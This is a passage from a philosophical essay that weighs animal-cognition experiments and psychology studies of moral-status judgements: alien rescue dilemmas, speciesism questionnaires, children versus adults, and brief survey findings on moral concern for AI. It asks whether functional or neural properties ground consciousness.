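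Gutfreund finds similar circular reasoning in an experiment on rhesus monkeys by Ben-Haim and colleagues. The monkeys had to look at a target that always appeared on the opposite side of a screen from a cue. When the cue lasted 400 milliseconds, they learned to use it and found the target faster. When it lasted 17 milliseconds, they looked towards the cue and were slower. Humans behaved in the same way and said they were aware of only the longer cue. The experimenters inferred that the monkeys had also consciously seen only the longer cue. Gutfreund objects that this assumes an animal that responds like a human also has similar experiences.

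For someone who thinks consciousness must be either a functional property (F) or a neural one (N), the circularity is less of a problem with monkeys than with crows. If monkeys have both properties, they are clear cases, as rats are, but a crow that passed the same test might have only F.

Scientists have escaped circles like this before. Early users of thermometers couldn't check that mercury expands evenly as it warms without a thermometer they already trusted, so they compared different instruments to see which gave consistent results. We can also compare different signs of pain, and in Crook's octopuses, the grooming, the avoidance of a place and the nerve activity all suggested pain. But all these signs concern how the octopus detects and uses information about its injury, so their agreement can't show that F is enough for pain without N.

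We can still find out whether an animal has F despite the circle. For example, if researchers repeated Crook's experiment with a group that received acid and then salt water, they would learn whether octopuses remember and seek out the effect of an anaesthetic.

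## What people's judgements of moral status respond to

Experiments on octopuses and crows can't show whether F is enough for consciousness, so much of the argument rests on judgements about imaginary cases. Chalmers judges that we should save one human before five zombies, and Birch thinks it matters which of two beings facing torture is clearly conscious. Psychologists have studied judgements like these by changing one or two features of a being at a time and asking people whom they would save.

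People who favour beings with familiar bodies may be treating the body as a rough sign of who can feel, like a vet who takes shared neural mechanisms as evidence of consciousness. They may instead care about the body in itself, as a taxonomic chauvinist does.

### Aliens in a fire

Mazor, Risoli and colleagues, in *Behavioural Markers of Consciousness Shape Moral Status Judgments*, asked 652 English-speaking adults about pairs of almost identical species that scientists had discovered on a distant planet. A fire had trapped a group from each species, and the scientists could save only one. Participants chose which group to save, then rated how conscious each species was from 1 to 100. The researchers deliberately left "conscious" undefined.

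The species with the feature under study always had ten members in the fire. The size of the other group depended on the previous participant, rising by one if that person had saved the ten and falling by one if not. After enough participants, the number hovers around the point where people are divided, which gives a rough exchange rate between the two species. A first experiment with 50 people was too short for these numbers to settle. The second, with 212 people, produced the following rates:

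| Feature of the ten aliens | Number of aliens without it that counted as much |
|---|---|
| Can tell very similar objects apart, such as shades of red | 16.2 |
| Can link a flash of light to a treat that comes a second later | 14.6 |
| Wipe dirt off their faces after seeing it in a mirror | 12.6 |
| Have DNA with the same building blocks as ours | 12.2 |
| Have eyes side by side, not one above the other | 11.1 |
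| Have red blood, not yellow | 10.9 |
| Have two limbs, not five | 10.1 |
| Hide when caught stealing food | 9.7 |

Participants valued the lives of aliens that could distinguish fine shades of red 60 percent more. They more likely did so because they took this ability as a sign of richer experience than because they valued the ability itself, since they also rated these aliens as more conscious. Signs of self-awareness fit this explanation less well. Participants thought that hiding after a theft was good evidence of consciousness, but they gave no priority to aliens that did this.

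A third, preregistered experiment repeated the design with 390 people. Only the number of limbs and the habit of hiding had no significant effect on whom people saved. Features that raised ratings of consciousness more also tended to raise the value people placed on a life more. The correlation was 0.69 across all eight features and 0.99 without the two signs of self-awareness, though the higher figure is based on only six features.

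The DNA result is the closest these experiments come to N, and it shows a modest preference. If ten aliens with our kind of DNA count as much as about twelve without it, each has a weight of roughly 1.2, far below the determinacy multipliers of 5 or 10 needed to change many of the vet's decisions. The preference for red blood may be even smaller. If everyone used blood colour only to break ties, they would save the red-blooded group when both groups had ten members, and the yellow-blooded group when it had eleven and the red-blooded group had ten. The number would then alternate between ten and eleven and average 10.5, close to the result.

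People who saved the aliens with human-like DNA or blood also rated them as more conscious, while people who saved the other group saw no difference in consciousness between the two. We would expect this if biology mattered to them as a sign of consciousness. But Mazor and colleagues point out that a third factor, such as religious belief, could explain both responses. People who had just let the human-like aliens die might also have preferred to think the two groups were equally conscious.

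An earlier study, *Do you believe that aliens feel pain?*, gives some reason to think that people treat bodies as evidence. Participants considered an encounter between a human and an alien and judged how likely the alien was to have a belief and to be in pain. Adding humanoid features made them more willing to say that the alien was in pain, whereas their judgements about its belief depended mainly on how it functioned. This is some evidence against Dung's suggestion that our ordinary concept of consciousness is functional, but people could have a functional concept and still treat a humanoid body as evidence that an alien has the right functions.

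### What happens when consciousness is equal

To separate the two explanations, researchers have to convince participants that both beings are equally conscious and then see whether the preference remains. Mazor and colleagues tried this in a further experiment with 502 people. Three alien species differed only in blood colour, and the scientists could save ten aliens with red blood, ten with yellow blood or eleven with green blood. Half the participants learned that all three species had the same level of consciousness and experienced the world in exactly the same way. The other half learned only that the three species' blood was the same temperature.

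Most people in both halves of the sample, 445 in all, saved the eleven green-blooded aliens. Of the 57 who saved one fewer alien, 52 chose the red-blooded group. Knowing that the aliens were equally conscious did not remove this preference, as 29 people who knew this saved the red-blooded group, compared with 23 in the other half.

So some people prefer familiar blood even when told that it makes no difference to experience. But the experiment is a weak test of whether beliefs about consciousness usually explain the preference. Everyone had read that the species were "exactly identical, except for one difference", so people in the comparison group may already have assumed that the aliens were equally conscious. The researchers checked that participants remembered the difference in blood colour, but didn't ask whether they believed the claim about consciousness. Because almost nine in ten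 people chose the larger group, the result also depends on a small minority.

In a stronger test, Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022, *Humans first*) asked 250 Americans to imagine cognitively impaired humans and chimpanzees with the same mental capacities and an equal capacity for pain and suffering. One human and one chimpanzee had a fatal disease, and there was medicine for only one. When both had the higher of two levels of capacity, 78 percent of participants favoured the human, 19 percent thought it equally right to save either and 3 percent favoured the chimpanzee. Even when the chimpanzee had the higher level and the human the lower, 66 percent favoured the human.

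The researchers asked participants to rate the animals' capacities and excluded those who still rated the chimpanzees as less mentally capable. The results followed the same pattern when they also excluded people who thought chimpanzees suffered less. This is good evidence that many people put humans first for reasons other than the capacity to feel, but it doesn't show that species is the only other reason. The disease was fatal, and participants may have thought that the human would lose more years of life or leave more people grieving. An injury that both would survive, like the one in the vet's surgery, would have avoided this problem.

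A preference for humans is also different from a preference for beings that share our neural mechanisms. In another of the 2022 experiments, 85 percent of participants favoured humans over monkeys, but only 55 to 60 percent favoured humans over extraterrestrials called Atlans. In a follow-up, people were also more willing to harm a monkey than an Atlan to help a human, although they rated typical monkeys and Atlans as about equally intelligent and equally like humans. If people cared about sharing the relevant neural mechanisms, we would expect monkeys to fare better than Atlans, since monkeys probably have those mechanisms and an extraterrestrial probably doesn't. Caviola and colleagues tentatively suggest that people have a specific bias against animals. However, participants learned nothing about the Atlans' brains, and may have imagined them as humans who merely looked different.

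### Whom should an alien rescue?

The experiment most relevant to the parallel argument varies the rescuer's species. Caviola and colleagues described humans, Atlans and a second extraterrestrial species, the Bredlans, all with equally advanced minds. They asked 214 people what a human or an Atlan rescuer ought to do.

| Rescuer and choice | Should save the human | Should toss a coin | Should save the extraterrestrial |
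|---|---|---|---|
| Human choosing between a human and an Atlan | 56% | 43% | 1% |
| Atlan choosing between a human and an Atlan | 14% | 46% | 40% |
| Atlan choosing between a human and a Bredlan | 18% | 72% | 10% |

Many participants thought the Atlan could favour its own species, as Nozick's general principle allows. They would presumably also let Birch's reflective bird put a sparrow before a human, so the bird's argument would not count against their view. But they were somewhat less willing to let Atlans favour their own species than to let humans do so, which suggests that some of them thought humans mattered more regardless of who was choosing.

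The last row is similar to the Martian vet test. An Atlan belongs to neither the human nor the Bredlan species, and 72 percent thought it should toss a coin. Most people therefore don't seem to think that humans have a higher moral status than equally intelligent extraterrestrials. When they favour a human, they are more likely to be expressing loyalty, which can't justify a priority that applies to every rescuer.

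People were more likely to say that humans should favour their own species than that chimpanzees should. In a separate experiment, participants had to choose which of two equally capable groups should be given food. Seventy-nine percent said that a human should give it to the humans, but only 60 percent said that a chimpanzee should give it to the chimpanzees.

### Is the preference a prejudice?

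In *The Moral Standing of Animals*, Caviola, Everett and Faber (2018) developed a six-item questionnaire to measure speciesism. People rate their agreement with statements such as "Morally, animals always count for less than humans" from 1 to 7. In a sample of 1,108 Americans, the average score was 3.6, slightly below the midpoint. When 333 people from another sample answered the questions again four weeks later, their two scores correlated at 0.88, so the questionnaire seems to measure a stable attitude.

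The researchers then compared 242 people's speciesism scores with their answers to established questionnaires about other attitudes. Speciesism correlated at 0.41 with sexism, 0.32 with racism and 0.17 with homophobia. It also correlated at 0.42 with social dominance orientation, which is support for inequality between social groups. When they controlled for this orientation, the link with racism disappeared and the link with sexism fell to 0.20. They conclude that a general acceptance of hierarchy helps explain all these attitudes.

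These correlations support Singer's comparison as a claim about psychology, but they are moderate. A correlation of 0.32 means that differences in racism account for only about 10 percent of the variation in speciesism, so many people who put humans first are not racists. The questionnaire also doesn't control for beliefs about consciousness. Someone who thinks animals feel less could agree, for that reason, that they always count for less. The questionnaire leaves out statements about animals' capacity to suffer to avoid measuring such beliefs, but the beliefs can still influence the answers.

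The correlations also don't establish prejudice in Kagan's sense, which requires people to accept evidence they would normally consider inadequate. According to a post from Oxford's Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics about the research, what to make of the findings is a separate, moral question, though people who oppose racism might see the connection as a reason to examine their attitude to animals. That seems right, because learning that a belief often accompanies bad ones is a reason to check its support, though the support may prove adequate.

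Children put humans before animals much less often than adults do. In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, Wilks and Caviola (2021) asked children aged five to nine and a group of adults which of two sinking boats they would save. When one boat held a human and the other a dog, 85 percent of the adults saved the human and 8 percent saved the dog. Among the children, 35 percent saved the human, 28 percent saved the dog and the rest couldn't decide. When the choice was between one human and 100 dogs, 71 percent of the children saved the dogs, while 61 percent of the adults saved the human. Yet the children and adults gave similar ratings of how intelligent humans and dogs are and how much they can feel.

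Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Becoming Speciesist*, found a similar difference between adults and children in the United States and Spain when participants chose between saving people and monkeys that were equally clever and equally able to feel pain and emotion. The researchers scored each choice as −1 for saving the person, 0 for being unable to decide and 1 for saving the monkey. When the person and monkey were both very clever, American adults averaged −0.62 and children −0.14, while Spanish adults averaged −0.60 and children −0.18.

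Wilks and Caviola suggest that adults' strong preference may be learned from their society. If so, we can't assume it is a fixed part of human nature. But people also learn arithmetic and the wrongness of slavery from their society, so this doesn't settle whether adults or children are right. Children's judgements are also influenced by things that have no plausible bearing on moral status. For example, children who regularly spent time with dogs valued dogs more.

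Adults' judgements also vary with how they think. Caviola and Capraro (2020), in *Liking but devaluing animals*, found that when people thought emotionally, they tended to distinguish between animals by likeability, and when they deliberated, by moral status. A vet might therefore give an octopus more weight after deliberating. Kahane and Caviola (2022), in *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?*, consider whether findings about the sources of such intuitions could debunk them. That inference needs the same care as the evolutionary arguments about our preference for N.

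### Silicon and neurons

According to *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (2024), most people don't yet explicitly regard artificial intelligences as deserving moral consideration. But many somewhat support protecting them from cruelty and giving legal rights to those that are sentient. People who would give a sentient machine rights apparently don't think what the machine is made of rules out moral status, although they might still rank it below a sentient animal.

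The same study used a conjoint experiment, which varies many features at once, to compare how 11 features of artificial systems affect moral concern. This method can separate the effect of a humanlike appearance from that of cooperative or emotional behaviour. To learn whether participants value the appearance itself, researchers would also have to hold constant how much participants think the system feels.

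Mazor and colleagues suggest that the preference for human-like biology may put a hard limit on the moral status people would grant to artificial systems. Their figures for DNA and blood indicate a much softer limit, since two or three extra lives were enough to outweigh either feature. However, all their aliens ate berries and had eyes and limbs, so they were far more like us than a computer is.

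None of these experiments varied the neural mechanism behind a function, which is the difference that matters in the vet's surgery. Researchers could describe two alien species that remember injuries and make the same sacrifices to avoid them, only one of which has brain circuits like ours. They could tell some participants that the two species feel equal pain and check that these participants believe it. Participants would then choose which group to spare from an injury that both species would survive. A choice between ten aliens of each species, and then between ten with familiar circuits and eleven without, would show whether people use the circuits only to break ties. If the preference for familiar circuits disappeared among participants who believed the pain was equal, the circuits had probably served as evidence of pain. Participants who kept the preference despite that belief would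 be taxonomic chauvinists.

Birch's case would be harder to test. If Papineau is right, researchers can't truthfully tell participants that an animal with F but without N is as conscious as one with both, or that it is less conscious. They would have to explain that there is no fact of the matter, and many participants would probably take this to mean that nobody knows. Even a perfectly designed survey wouldn't answer the vet's question. It would show only how many people share her preference, which doesn't justify acting on it, just as some people's preference for red-blooded aliens doesn't give a doctor a reason to treat red-blooded patients first.
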